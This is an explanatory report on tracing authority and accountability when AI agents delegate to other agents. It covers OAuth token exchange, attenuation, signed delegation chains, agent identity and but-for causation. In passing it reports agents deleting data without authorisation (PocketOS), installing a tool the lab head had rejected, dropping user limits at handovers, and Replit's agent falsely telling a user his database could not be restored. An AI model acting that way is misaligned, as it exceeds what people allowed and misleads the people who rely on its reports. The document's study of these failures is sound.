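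## How authority passes from user to orchestrator to subagent

In the mistagged-volume case, the orchestrator read the engineer's request and instructed the storage subagent, which received no instruction from the engineer directly. To trace the deletion back to a person, the company has to find out whether the authority to delete volumes came from the engineer, and whether the orchestrator's instruction kept the meaning of the engineer's request. Cryptography can help a good deal with the first question but only a little with the second.

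### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), distinguishes two ways for a program to act for somebody. Under impersonation, the program gets a credential that identifies that person, and any system that accepts the credential treats the program as that person. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the credential names both the program and the person it represents. A program can also use a credential that names only the program.

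Suppose the storage subagent deletes volume 7 at 14:02. The log entry depends on the credential.

| Arrangement | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Impersonation | 14:02, engineer, deleted volume 7 |
| Delegation | 14:02, storage subagent for engineer, by way of orchestrator, deleted volume 7 |
| The subagent's own credential | 14:02, storage subagent, deleted volume 7 |

Under impersonation, the engineer can't use this entry to show that a program chose which volume to delete. An engineer who deleted the volume by hand could also blame the agent. PocketOS had a similar problem because its agent used a token that Crane had created, and nothing in the token distinguished the agent from Crane.

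The subagent in the mistagged-volume case has its own role, so the company would get the last entry in the table. That entry correctly identifies the program but not the person whose request started the work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes such an action as authenticated but detached from the original authorisation.

When several agents share an API key, a log of its use doesn't show which of them acted. Many companies may have this problem. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated them as having independent identities.

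### Token exchange, field by field

OAuth is a family of standards that lets an application use somebody's account without knowing their password. An authorisation server issues the application a token, which other services accept. In a token exchange, a program presents a token it already has and requests another to use with the next service.

If the company used this system, the orchestrator would hold a token showing that it acts for the engineer. The subagent would receive that token along with its task and exchange it for one that the storage service accepts. These are the main fields in the subagent's exchange request.

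| Field | Meaning | In the mistagged-volume case |
|---|---|---|
| `subject_token` (required) | Identifies the party on whose behalf the program is asking | The token from the orchestrator, whose subject is the engineer |
| `actor_token` (optional) | Identifies the party that will act | The storage subagent's own token |
| `audience` or `resource` (optional) | The service where the program will use the new token | The storage service |
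| `scope` (optional) | The permissions requested | List and delete volumes |

The server checks the tokens and decides what to issue. A `may_act` field in the subject token can tell it who is allowed to act for the engineer. The new token might contain the following:

```
{
  "sub": "engineer",
  "aud": "storage-service",
  "scope": "volumes.list volumes.delete",
  "act": {
    "sub": "storage-subagent",
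    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` field names the subject, here the engineer. The outer `act` names the current actor, and the one nested inside it names the previous actor. With more handovers, the earliest actor would be the most deeply nested.

If a developer leaves out `actor_token`, the result is impersonation, because the server has only the subject's identity to put in the new token. Even with that field, the server might not issue a token that identifies both parties. A company can therefore use token exchange throughout and still have logs that list only the engineer.

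Jones and colleagues say that a service deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the token's top-level contents and the current actor. The nested names of earlier actors are there only for information. So the storage service may refuse the request because of the engineer or the subagent, but not because it came through an orchestrator that the company has stopped trusting.

Red Hat, a software company, built a demonstration whose policy engine departs from the standard by considering every actor in the chain. Red Hat says its tokens follow the standard's pattern, but they put the agent in the top-level `sub` field and the user, Alice, inside `act`. A service that followed the standard would wrongly conclude that Alice was acting for the agent. An investigator who didn't know about the difference could make the same mistake.

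Exchanging a token also does not tie the new token closely to the old one, so the subagent's token might still work even if the company cancelled the orchestrator's token a minute before the deletion. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that withdrawing a permission interrupt agents already at work, because a check at the start of a long task would miss a later change.

### Attenuation

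Attenuation is the rule that each step of a delegation may narrow the authority passed on and never widen it. If $G_0$ is the set of operations the user may perform and $G_i$ is the set granted to the $i$-th agent in the chain, the authority at the last step is the intersection of them all:

$$E_n = G_0 \cap G_1 \cap \dots \cap G_n.$$

Adding an agent to the chain can remove operations from this set but cannot add any.

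Suppose the engineer, the orchestrator and the storage subagent have these permissions:

$$\begin{aligned}
U &= \{\text{list volumes, make snapshots, restart servers, delete staging, delete production}\}\\
O &= \{\text{list volumes, make snapshots, restart servers, delete staging, read billing}\}\\
S &= \{\text{list volumes, delete staging, read billing}\}
\end{aligned}$$

When the engineer passes the task to the orchestrator, the authority shrinks to

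$$U \cap O = \{\text{list volumes, make snapshots, restart servers, delete staging}\}.$$

The engineer can delete production volumes, but the orchestrator can't do so for them. After the handover to the subagent, only two operations are left:

$$U \cap O \cap S = \{\text{list volumes, delete staging}\}.$$

Both programs are allowed to read the billing records, but the engineer isn't, so the subagent can't read them while working for the engineer. Without the intersection, the engineer could get the records through the subagent by asking the orchestrator, and the subagent would become a confused deputy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents built on language models are particularly prone to this because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever gives them an instruction.

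Red Hat's demonstration works the same way. A user called Bob belongs to Finance and Admin and can open three of five documents. When he uses an agent with access to Finance and Engineering, he can open only two: the Finance document, which both he and the agent can access, and a public document. The system also refuses any request from an agent that isn't acting for a user.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that token exchange can record who passed authority to whom, but doesn't calculate a smaller grant at each step. To narrow grants this way, services would also need a common way to compare permissions, which Otsuka and colleagues note they lack. As a result, a service often cannot tell automatically whether "manage storage" in one system is wider than "delete volumes" in another.

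*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes an exact rule under which a new token gets the greatest authority that fits within both its parent token and the request for it. If the orchestrator may delete at most five volumes before 15:00 and requests a token for the subagent that allows 20 deletions until 17:00, the subagent gets five deletions until 15:00. The child token must include every limit in its parent, since leaving one out would remove it. A service must refuse an action if the token contains a kind of limit the service doesn't recognise.

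Under this rule, the orchestrator's own token remains valid after it creates a narrower one for the subagent, so narrowing the subagent's authority does not protect against the orchestrator. Asor suggests short-lived tokens that can be revoked early.

The wrong tag defeats these calculations too, although a limit of five deletions might have saved the production volume by luck.

### Signing each step

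In ordinary token exchange, the authorisation server alone writes the list of actors. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) objects that an agent that passes on authority leaves no independent evidence of doing so, and that the list omits the limits applied at each step. Several proposals from 2026 add digital signatures to supply that evidence. A signature shows that someone with a particular secret key approved an exact piece of data, and it stops matching if the data changes.

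The Human Delegation Provenance protocol, described by Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, starts with a record of what a person authorised. It names the person, states their intent in ordinary language, and can list the permitted tools and the maximum number of handovers. The issuer signs this record to produce a root signature $\sigma_0$. Each agent that receives the task adds an entry $h_i$ with its name, the time and a summary of what it intends to do. The signature on the $n$-th entry covers everything before it:

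$$\sigma_n = \text{Sign}\big(\sigma_0, (h_1,\sigma_1), \dots, (h_{n-1},\sigma_{n-1}), h_n\big).$$

If someone later changes the orchestrator's entry, its signature and every signature after it stop matching. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session number can check the chain without contacting a server. However, if someone removes the last entry, the shorter chain apparently still passes the checks, because no later signature depends on the missing one.

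In the protocol's first version, the issuer's key signs every entry. Dalugoda acknowledges that this proves the issuer recorded a step, but not that the named agent took it. A later version is supposed to give each agent its own key. The protocol also doesn't enforce the authorised scope, and it can't detect when an agent signs its real name to a misleading summary.

Liu and colleagues propose adding a record to the OAuth token for each handover of authority. The authorisation server has to sign the record, and their draft recommends that the agent passing on the authority sign it too. With both signatures, neither a dishonest server nor a single agent could invent a delegation. The authority may stay the same or narrow at each step. The server can also pause a handover and ask the user to approve it, for example when the operation is risky or the receiving agent is new.

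Asor's draft focuses on enforcing the limits. Each token contains a cryptographic fingerprint of its parent, so an agent can't claim that its authority came from a broader token. The storage service would check every link between tokens before deleting anything.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) lets a company choose between "declared" chains, which rely on trusting the authorisation server, and "verified" chains, in which each actor signs its own step. The recipient of a handover can also sign an optional receipt accepting responsibility for it. "Responsibility" must have a limited meaning here, since the recipient may be a program. The draft does not cover the safety of the instructions or the company's rules about who may authorise what.

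In *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), the authorisation system instead stores delegations as relations in a graph. The engineer delegates to the orchestrator, the orchestrator delegates to the subagent, and each link can carry conditions, such as an expiry time or a requirement that the agent run on secure hardware. The system follows these links every time an agent asks to do something. A company can remove a link and the change applies at the next check, whereas a token's contents are fixed once the server issues it. An investigator who relies on the graph has to trust the organisation that maintains it.

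| Proposal | What a valid record or check establishes | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Dalugoda | A person's authorisation was recorded, and nobody has altered the entries that follow it | Working software and estimated speeds |
| Liu and colleagues | The server approved each handover and, with the optional signature, so did the agent that made it | A worked example |
| Asor | No token in the chain has more authority than its parent | A code library, and test chains that software should accept or reject |
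| Prasad and colleagues | In a verified chain, each actor signed its own step | Worked examples and test data for the encoding |
| Ibrahim and Li | The required links and conditions hold when the agent acts | Mathematical proofs, and speed tests on large synthetic models |

This is reasonable evidence that the mechanisms can work as designed. It doesn't show what happens when busy companies configure them, or when agents pass each other ambiguous tasks.

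### Whether production systems can trace the authority

In an April 2026 survey based on about 80 sources, Otsuka and colleagues make the sweeping claim that when a person authorises an agent that delegates to another, which delegates to a third, the question of who authorised the final action "has no answer in any production system". They also claim, more narrowly, that no deployed protocol can prove cryptographically which person authorised a specific action three or four steps down.

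The narrower claim still seems right for standard protocols. The IETF's work since April has mostly been proposals. Minutes of a June meeting (IETF, 2026) record 32 drafts about agents in six months, seven of them on delegation. Participants discussed whether to combine those seven or whether it was "way too early". *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a July draft, reports that the IETF's OAuth group added agents acting for users to its official remit in June. It also says that no standard defines a portable record of which agent used whose credential, for what operation, and through which delegations.

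Later sources are no more encouraging. In August, Reece's *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (2026) said that existing mechanisms do not adequately express, limit or verify authority that agents pass on repeatedly. By September, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* found proposals converging on signed delegation chains in which authority narrows, but called this an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. Zhou and Zhang likewise describe the main industry protocols for agents as covering broad permissions and identity checks between two endpoints.

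Since 2020, a company that runs its own authorisation server has been able to record nested actors. It could use that record to look up which engineer's token started a chain of three agents, though anyone relying on the record would have to trust the server. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block runs a combination of agent identity standards and OAuth in production, but they don't say that it traces several handovers. The later sources mostly describe missing standards and do not inspect companies' private systems, so they cannot rule out that a company has built a working system for tracing these handovers.

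Tracing gets much harder when the orchestrator belongs to one company and the subagent to another. Each company keeps its own logs, and no common standard requires them to match.

### When the instruction changes on the way

Suppose the company has adopted all of this. The engineer signs the request "remove unused staging volumes". The orchestrator turns it into "delete every staging volume with no server attached", signs the handover and passes the subagent a token that lets it list and delete staging volumes. The subagent does exactly as instructed. Every signature is valid, and the authority narrowed at each step.

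The orchestrator has still changed the instruction. It replaced "unused", a judgement about whether anyone still needed a volume, with "no server attached", a test that software can run. It also replaced "remove", which might have left room for taking a snapshot first, with "delete", which doesn't suggest one. Suppose seven of the company's 12 volumes with the "staging" tag have no server: five abandoned ones, one that a tester is keeping for its data, and the mistagged production volume. The engineer wanted to get rid of five volumes, but the orchestrator ordered the subagent to delete seven, and the token permitted it to delete all 12.

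Attenuation checks the order against the token, and the order passed because seven is fewer than 12. The orchestrator stayed well within its authority but still asked for more than the engineer wanted. Attenuation didn't detect this because it doesn't check the order against the engineer's request.

The subagent received the orchestrator's guess about how to test for "unused" as an order, with no sign that the engineer had never approved it. It would be unfair to blame the orchestrator just for rewording the request, because somebody had to turn "unused" into a test. If the orchestrator had passed on the engineer's exact words, the subagent would have had to guess.

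When Anthropic built auto mode for Claude Code, it noticed that the orchestrator's instruction appears inside a subagent where the user's message would normally be, so the task looks fully authorised. To a checking model given only the subagent's conversation, the agent would appear to be deleting every unattached staging volume at the user's request.

Anthropic therefore also runs its checking model when the orchestrator hands over the task. At that point, the model can still identify the instruction as the orchestrator's choice and block the handover. Another check, when the subagent returns its results, covers everything the subagent did and is meant mainly to catch a subagent that malicious text has hijacked during the task. This check can only add a warning for the orchestrator, and the volumes would be gone by then.

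Auto mode's strict rule on vague requests might well have stopped the order at the handover. But the checking model usually errs by treating a related request as consent, and "remove unused staging volumes" is very closely related to the order. Anthropic has published the checking model's overall error rates, but not its error rates for handovers.

Explicit prohibitions can get lost too. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, describes a pattern in which agents pass on the user's goal at every handover but weaken the user's limit, then drop it, and finally break it, without any attacker being involved. If the engineer had added "but leave anything the testers are keeping", the orchestrator might have dropped those words as a detail and passed on the rest.

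Monitoring the subagent's behaviour would not reliably reveal such a change. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a system that groups all the actions taken under one delegation and flags new kinds of action that no new approval covers. In its example, an agent meant to summarise sales figures starts by reading the sales file, as intended. If the agent then began to share files, the system could detect this without reading any prompts. In a clean-up, however, deletions are expected, so deleting the production volume would look like the other six deletions, especially since the volume was mislabelled.

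Keeping the engineer's own words with the task would help more. Dalugoda's protocol does this, because the root signature covers the statement of intent. The subagent could compare "remove unused staging volumes" with the orchestrator's order and ask whether "unused" meant more than "unattached". An investigator could make the same comparison later and be sure that nobody had edited the request since. Neither could do this if the record contained only the final order. The protocol doesn't make the comparison itself, though, and the subagent might ignore the difference.

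### What a complete chain would leave open

Red Hat writes that in an incident investigation, "the token itself tells the story". Otsuka and colleagues say that multi-agent systems will remain unaccountable until each handover carries proof of its origin and limits that nobody can widen.

A complete chain would settle some disputes. The engineer could not plausibly deny making the request, and the vendor could not claim that the engineer had written the orchestrator's order. A missing record can also be informative. At PocketOS, no chain would have linked the deletion to a person, because nobody had requested it. If Railway had required a signed chain before deleting a volume, the agent's stolen authority would have been useless, but Railway would also have had to turn away every customer whose software couldn't produce such a chain.

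The chain of authority for the mistagged volume, however, contains only the engineer, the orchestrator and the subagent, because those are the parties through which authority passed. It leaves out the colleague who applied the wrong tag, the person who decided that a tag was enough to permit a deletion, the manager who didn't pay for snapshots, and the vendor's developers, who influenced how the orchestrator rewrites requests. People outside the chain made most of the decisions that led to this loss.

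The engineer would be the only person in the record, alongside two programs, which could make matters worse for them if a manager went looking for somebody to blame. The orchestrator's signature doesn't help much, since it proves that the program used its key, not that anybody at the company or the vendor agreed with the new wording. Whatever the signatures show, agency law has its own rules about agents who appoint subagents, and a contract may stop a claim for compensation partway along the chain.

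So a complete chain is good evidence of who passed on authority, but it does not settle accountability. The chain would be more useful if the engineer had also approved the orchestrator's rewritten order, which the consent step proposed by Liu and colleagues would allow. The engineer would then have seen the words "every staging volume with no server attached" and could have objected that the tester was keeping one, but still would not have known about the tag.

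## What an agent identity can establish

The name "storage subagent" in the log entry for the deleted volume could refer to a product, to the copy of it that the company configured, or to a single process that ran for a few minutes that afternoon. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that engineers at a recent IETF meeting discussed this ambiguity because the OAuth standards have not always distinguished a piece of software from a running instance of it. She suggests that the best reason to identify an agent may be to help determine liability when something goes wrong.

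An agent identity is a name that belongs to one agent alone. Many agents lack one and work under a name that belongs to a person or that several programs share.

### Four arrangements

Suppose three copies of the storage subagent were running at 14:02, when the production volume disappeared. One was working for the engineer, one for another employee and one on a schedule. The way the company names its agents determines what an investigator can learn from the log.

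| Arrangement | Name in the log | What the investigator learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own credential | engineer | Whose account deleted the volume | Whether the engineer or a program did it |
| A shared service account | automation | That something using this account did it | Which program, and for whom |
| One identity per agent | storage-subagent | Which agent did it | Which of the three copies, and so whose request |
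| One identity per running instance | storage-subagent, copy 2 | Which process did it | Whose request it was handling, unless another record links the two |

An agent that runs on a developer's machine often uses the developer's own credential, which at least leads an investigator to someone they can question. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that such an agent can impersonate the user and act with all of the user's access.

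An investigator can't tell from a shared account alone which program or person used it. If a backup script and a cost-reporting tool also use the account, the investigator has to rule them out one by one. Even that may not be enough if somebody else has a copy of the account's key.

The company in the example gives the subagent its own identity, so an investigator can rule out the script and the reporting tool. To find out which copy of the subagent deleted the volume, the investigator would have to compare the time of the deletion with the orchestrator's records.

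Giving each running instance its own identity removes that step. Otsuka and colleagues describe a system called SPIFFE, which checks the properties of a process and then issues it a short-lived certificate. SPIFFE can distinguish thousands of copies of the same agent, but it authenticates "the container and not the content". The certificate proves that a trusted process was running, but not what the process would do. Copy 2 will also have shut down long before anyone investigates, so its name is useful only if the company recorded the task it was given.

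Companies use all of these arrangements. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* gives the sample as 228 IT and security professionals, surveyed in January 2026. Agents acted under a human user's identity in 31% of their organisations, used shared accounts in 43%, and had a dedicated identity in 36%. In 52%, agents used an "application or workload identity", which could mean one name per application or one per process. The shares add up to more than 100% because many organisations use several arrangements.

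The survey also found that 68% of organisations could not "very clearly" distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The title of the Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), leaves out "very", but some of the 68% could presumably make the distinction with a bit of work. In fact, 69% of respondents agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever initiated it, though only 25% agreed strongly. Respondents were judging their own systems, and the survey's sponsor, Aembit, sells identity management for agents. Even so, many companies would probably have trouble with an investigation like this one.

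### When the agent changes but its name does not

Suppose the vendor replaces the subagent's model on Monday. On Tuesday, somebody adds "finish clean-ups without asking" to its system prompt, and on Wednesday the subagent deletes the volume. The vendor removes the new line on Thursday. On Friday, the investigator gives "storage-subagent" the same request in a test account, and it asks for confirmation before deleting anything.

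The name, its permissions and its log history stayed the same all week, but the software the investigator tested on Friday was different from the software that deleted the volume. The access-control system compares the name on the credential with its policies, so it would not detect changes to the software.

Otsuka and colleagues separate things that people tend to combine under one name. A model's identity consists of its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its architecture and its training history, and it lasts until somebody retrains the model. An agent's identity comes from its configuration, including its system prompt, tools and credentials, which can all change from one task to the next. A workload identity belongs to one running process. Authority delegated by a user lasts as long as the grant.

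An investigator would therefore want the log to record the versions of the model, prompt and tools as well as the agent's name. The company could save its own prompts and lists of tools, but it would have to take the vendor's word for the model, because the vendor rents it from another firm. Developers publish "model cards" that describe a model's training and intended use, but as Otsuka and colleagues point out, a card doesn't prove that a company is running the model described. Even with a complete record, an investigator might not be able to reconstruct what happened, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

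*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering a hash of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights do. Two agents built on the same release have the same hash, so it identifies the model but not the agent. Outsiders also can't recompute the hash while the agent is running, because the owner keeps the weights secret, so the proposal is to monitor the agent's behaviour for changes instead. In the paper's example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system raises an alert if the response time differs from this by more than 45 milliseconds, or three standard deviations.

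A new model that was only 30 milliseconds slower would pass this check, and a slow network could trigger a false alert. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error and suggest monitoring more aspects of behaviour, such as how often the agent refuses requests. Response time would be a poor check on the storage subagent, because the line added on Tuesday could make it far more dangerous without slowing it down.

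Whether the subagent was still "the same agent" on Wednesday depends on the purpose of the question. A stable name is convenient for granting access, because an administrator doesn't want to rewrite every policy after each update. But each change should count as a new version when someone is trying to explain a deletion.

### NIST's project

In their concept paper of February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked whether the information that makes up an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task. They also asked how to handle authority that an agent exercises "on behalf of" someone, tie an agent's identity to a person's, and revoke an agent's keys. Other questions covered tamper-proof logs and non-repudiation, meaning evidence that prevents an actor from later denying an action. NIST wants this evidence to connect the agent's action to a human authorisation.

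Non-repudiation would settle only part of a dispute over the volume. If the engineer says "I never asked for that", they might mean that they never sent the request, that they never approved the deletion, or that the request didn't cover a production volume. If nobody else had the engineer's key, a signed request is good evidence that they sent it, and a signed approval is good evidence that they approved the deletion. Neither signature shows what the request covered. This dispute depends on the difference between human intent and agent execution, and Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, describes two industry coalitions' request for a clear distinction between them.

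NIST took comments on the paper until 2 April, and *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that runs the project, has since released a summary of them. The August post, which also draws on the comments, describes a common pattern in which people give their own passwords and other credentials to agents, leaving nobody clearly accountable for what happens under the shared name. It proposes giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

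The post also warns that approval fatigue undermines the accountability that human approval was meant to provide.

The project is still at an early stage. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) was the next post in the series, on 27 October. The listing for Galluzzo's talk on 10 November still described the NCCoE's demonstration as "planned". On the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the centre now writes "SI", for superintelligence, instead of "AI"), the status is "Soliciting Comments" and a draft project description is still to come. NIST eventually intends to build an example system from commercial products and publish a guide to it. For now, a company that wants to give its agents identities has NIST's questions and general advice, but no tested NIST design to copy.

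### Tying an agent to an owner

Ramil and colleagues tie each agent cryptographically to a human owner, which goes further than recording a name in a log. The agent has an identifier derived from its public key. The owner signs a statement of ownership, and the system records it on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. The owner then signs a separate grant that lets the agent do something for a limited time.

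In symbols, owner $u$ has authorised agent $a$ to take action $p$ at time $t$ if

$$(u,a) \in \text{Own} \;\wedge\; (u,a,p,t_{\text{start}},t_{\text{end}}) \in \text{Del} \;\wedge\; t_{\text{start}} \le t \le t_{\text{end}} \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{Revoked}(u,a,p,t).$$

Here Own is the set of recorded ownerships and Del is the set of grants. The owner must therefore have claimed the agent and granted the permission, and the agent must act within the permitted period and before any revocation. In the paper's example, Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 for 30 days.

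The signature proves that somebody with the owner's key claimed the agent. Unless someone stole the key, the owner can't later say that the agent belonged to somebody else. Ramil and colleagues write that their system can prove "who is liable", which is too strong, because a signature doesn't create a legal duty to pay for every loss. They also allow owners to use pseudonyms, so a victim might have proof that a particular key controlled the agent and still not know whom to sue.

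In the mistagged-volume case, somebody at the company, perhaps the head of the storage team, would have to sign as the subagent's owner, so the company would know whom to question first. But the signature would add no evidence about the wrong tag or the orchestrator's rewording, and the vendor would not have signed anything. The tie between the subagent and its owner is best understood as a way to assign accountability in advance, with a signature that makes the assignment hard to disown.

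Linking an agent to its owner can also expose the owner. Flanagan observes that a service can verify an agent's authority without learning who granted it. If services could link all of one person's agents, they might learn much more than which websites the person visited. In her example, a traveller needs a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are hiding from their employer. A company could reduce this exposure by keeping the link between agent and employee in its own records and disclosing it only after a loss.

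### Consequences for an identity

When something goes wrong, a company could revoke the access of an agent with a lasting name, let its reputation suffer, take money from a bond or blame the agent. These options can make it seem that the consequences can fall on the name.

Revoking access is the most practical of these, but it works better as prevention than as punishment. In Baron's survey, only 29% of respondents were very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access. Revocation can be too slow even in a careful design. In the example by Ramil and colleagues, trades above $10,000 wait for 64 blocks of the ledger, or about 13 minutes, and a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. That leaves Alice about 44 blocks, or nearly nine minutes, to notice a bad trade and stop it. Nobody could have revoked the PocketOS token in time without an enforced delay like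 this one.

Revoking the identity "storage-subagent" after the volume is gone would stop all the copies, including those doing useful work. If the company revoked only copy 2, it could start an identical copy a minute later. Either way, the company would bear the inconvenience. The wrong tag could also mislead the next agent.

A bad reputation might protect other people if companies shared records of what each agent had done and refused to deal with the worst agents. But a record is only useful if it describes the current software. An agent could earn a good reputation with one model and then switch to another, and Ramil and colleagues designed their behaviour check to catch this. An owner could also abandon a damaged name and register a new one. Ramil and colleagues propose a registration fee, which would make it expensive to create thousands of identities but might not discourage someone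 who needs just one. When an agent has a bad reputation, it is the vendor that suffers, through lost sales.

Money is the consequence that would help a victim most. An owner could lock up a sum in advance as a bond, and the system could pay it out after a loss. Ramil and colleagues accept that their protocol cannot compel any payment beyond such collateral. If the lost volume costs the company's clients $200,000 and the bond holds $10,000, the other $190,000 has to come from somewhere else. If the company funded the bond, the payment would help its clients but could not cover the company's own loss, because the company would be paying itself. Insurance would spread the cost more widely. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks NIST to require proof of safe behaviour before an agent may do sensitive work, and to connect that proof to insurance underwriting.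 An agent's identity could then help an insurer set the premium, but a person or company would still pay it.

It is easy to blame an agent, and people do, as in Cooper's phrase "rogue customer AI". Such a phrase can fairly describe what went wrong. But people who blame a colleague usually also expect a response, such as a believable apology or more care next time. An agent can produce an apology on request, and it may not remember the incident by the next session.

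### Explaining, paying and being deterred

One argument against holding an agent identity accountable is that accountability requires someone who can explain what happened, pay for the damage and be deterred by the prospect of paying. An agent identity is a name attached to software. It owns nothing and has no legal personhood, and a penalty can't deter the software behind it. On this view, the company must hold someone else accountable even if it gives the agent a name.

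One objection to the requirement to explain is that people often can't explain a loss either. The head of the storage team never saw the request and would have to reconstruct the events from logs, which may be more accurate than anybody's memory. An agent could search and summarise those logs faster. But somebody also has to vouch for the explanation and face consequences if it is false. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore his database, and the agent faced no consequences. The need for an explanation is therefore a reason to hold a person accountable mainly because consequences can deter people from giving false explanations.

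The requirement to pay seems too strict, since companies hold engineers accountable even though few could compensate them for a lost production database. An engineer might lose a bonus or a promotion, but that doesn't cover the company's loss. A bond gives an agent identity the means to pay, but the money comes from whoever funded the bond, so the funder, not the identity, has a reason to prevent the next loss.

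Deterrence is the hardest requirement for software to meet, but accountability arguably has other purposes. An employee who retires tomorrow has little to fear from the company, but their colleagues would still expect an account of what they did today. A developer can also use the record of a failure to train a model that is less likely to repeat it. This is probably more reliable than threatening an employee, but the improvement would come from the developer's decision to retrain the model, and it would affect every agent built on the new version, whatever its name. Penalising the identity "storage-subagent" would not change the behaviour of an identical agent at another company.

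Different parties may do the three things, although the argument also assumes that one party must be able to do them all. The vendor may be the only party that can explain why the orchestrator rewrote the request, an insurer may pay the clients, and the company may start taking snapshots to keep its premium from rising.

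## Reconstructing what caused the damage

The log entry for the deleted volume records only a time, a name and an operation, which don't explain the loss. An investigator would also want to know what each party asked for, what information the subagent had received and what rules applied at the time. The cloud provider can log only what reaches it, so much of this has to come from the company or the vendor.

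| Evidence | What it helps to show | Whether the cloud provider's log has it |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's request | What the engineer meant to authorise | No, because the provider never receives it |
| The orchestrator's instruction | Whether the task changed on the way | No, for the same reason |
| What the subagent had read | Whether it had any sign that the volume was in production | In part: the log may show that the subagent listed the volumes, but not what text the model received |
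| The tool calls | What the subagent did, and in what order | Only calls to the provider, and not, say, a search through local files |
| The permissions and tags at 14:02 | Why the system allowed the deletion | Only if it also recorded earlier changes to them, since somebody may have corrected the tag by now |
| Any approvals | Whether a person could have stopped the deletion | Not if the approval took place in the agent's own software |

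Railway had equally little information to work from after the PocketOS deletion. The command that Abdelwahab published contains no reference to the credential mismatch that, by Crane's account, the agent was trying to fix.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much such gaps matter. They collected 220 failed runs of AI agents on research and programming tasks, and kept each agent's full input as well as its output. An AI investigator that could search these records identified the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases, compared with 17% when it lacked the inputs and the description of the system. In an older set of 184 failures that recorded only the agents' outputs, they judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of cases.

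An investigator also has to look for damage that nobody has noticed. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent at a university laboratory that installed a tool after the head of the lab had decided against it. The head had said "continué", meaning "keep talking", and the agent took this as approval. A second AI agent found and removed one unauthorised package within a day but missed 107 unauthorised folders and an overwritten registry, which turned up only in a fuller review days later. Cuadros and Maiga reconstructed the events from conversation logs, shell command history, messages between the agents, and before-and-after comparisons of files.

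### The but-for test

Once the facts are clear, the usual starting point is the but-for test. An act is a but-for cause if the loss wouldn't have occurred without it, so applying the test means deciding what would have happened if the act had not taken place.

| Act or omission | What would have happened instead | Would the data have survived? |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's request | No clean-up that day | Yes, at least until the next clean-up |
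| The orchestrator's rewording | The subagent receives "remove unused staging volumes" | Unclear, because it might also have taken "unused" to mean "unattached" |
| The subagent's choice | The subagent checks what the volume is for before deleting it | Probably |
| The wrong tag | The colleague tags the volume "production" | Yes, because the system would have refused the deletion |
| The permission grant | The subagent may list volumes but not delete them | Yes |
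| The missing undo | The company has a recent snapshot | Yes, except for changes since the snapshot |

Nearly all of them pass, and the rewording might. Detaching the volume from its server would also pass, whoever did it, because AWS doesn't allow an attached volume to be deleted. The test identifies contributors but doesn't rank them or show which of them did something wrong, so the engineer's ordinary request passes as clearly as the colleague's mistake. The law therefore adds requirements, such as that the loss was foreseeable.

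Whether something was a but-for cause also depends on what is assumed to have happened instead, and people in a dispute will choose the alternative that suits them. The vendor can say that the company should never have let the subagent delete anything, which makes the permission grant a but-for cause. The company can reply that the realistic alternative was to require approval for each deletion, and that the engineer would probably have clicked "yes", so the data would have been lost anyway. The choice of alternative also matters for the missing undo. A snapshot would have saved the data, but a retention rule for volumes tagged "production" would not have, because this volume lacked the tag.

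The test can also miss a contributor. Suppose two copies of the subagent received the order, and copy 2 deleted the volume a second before copy 1 would have. The volume would have disappeared without copy 2, so copy 2 fails the test even though it deleted the volume. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) illustrates the problem with two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so Suzy's throw is not a cause under the test.

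### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's solution is to ask how much else would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. If the smallest number of changes is $k$, the act's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

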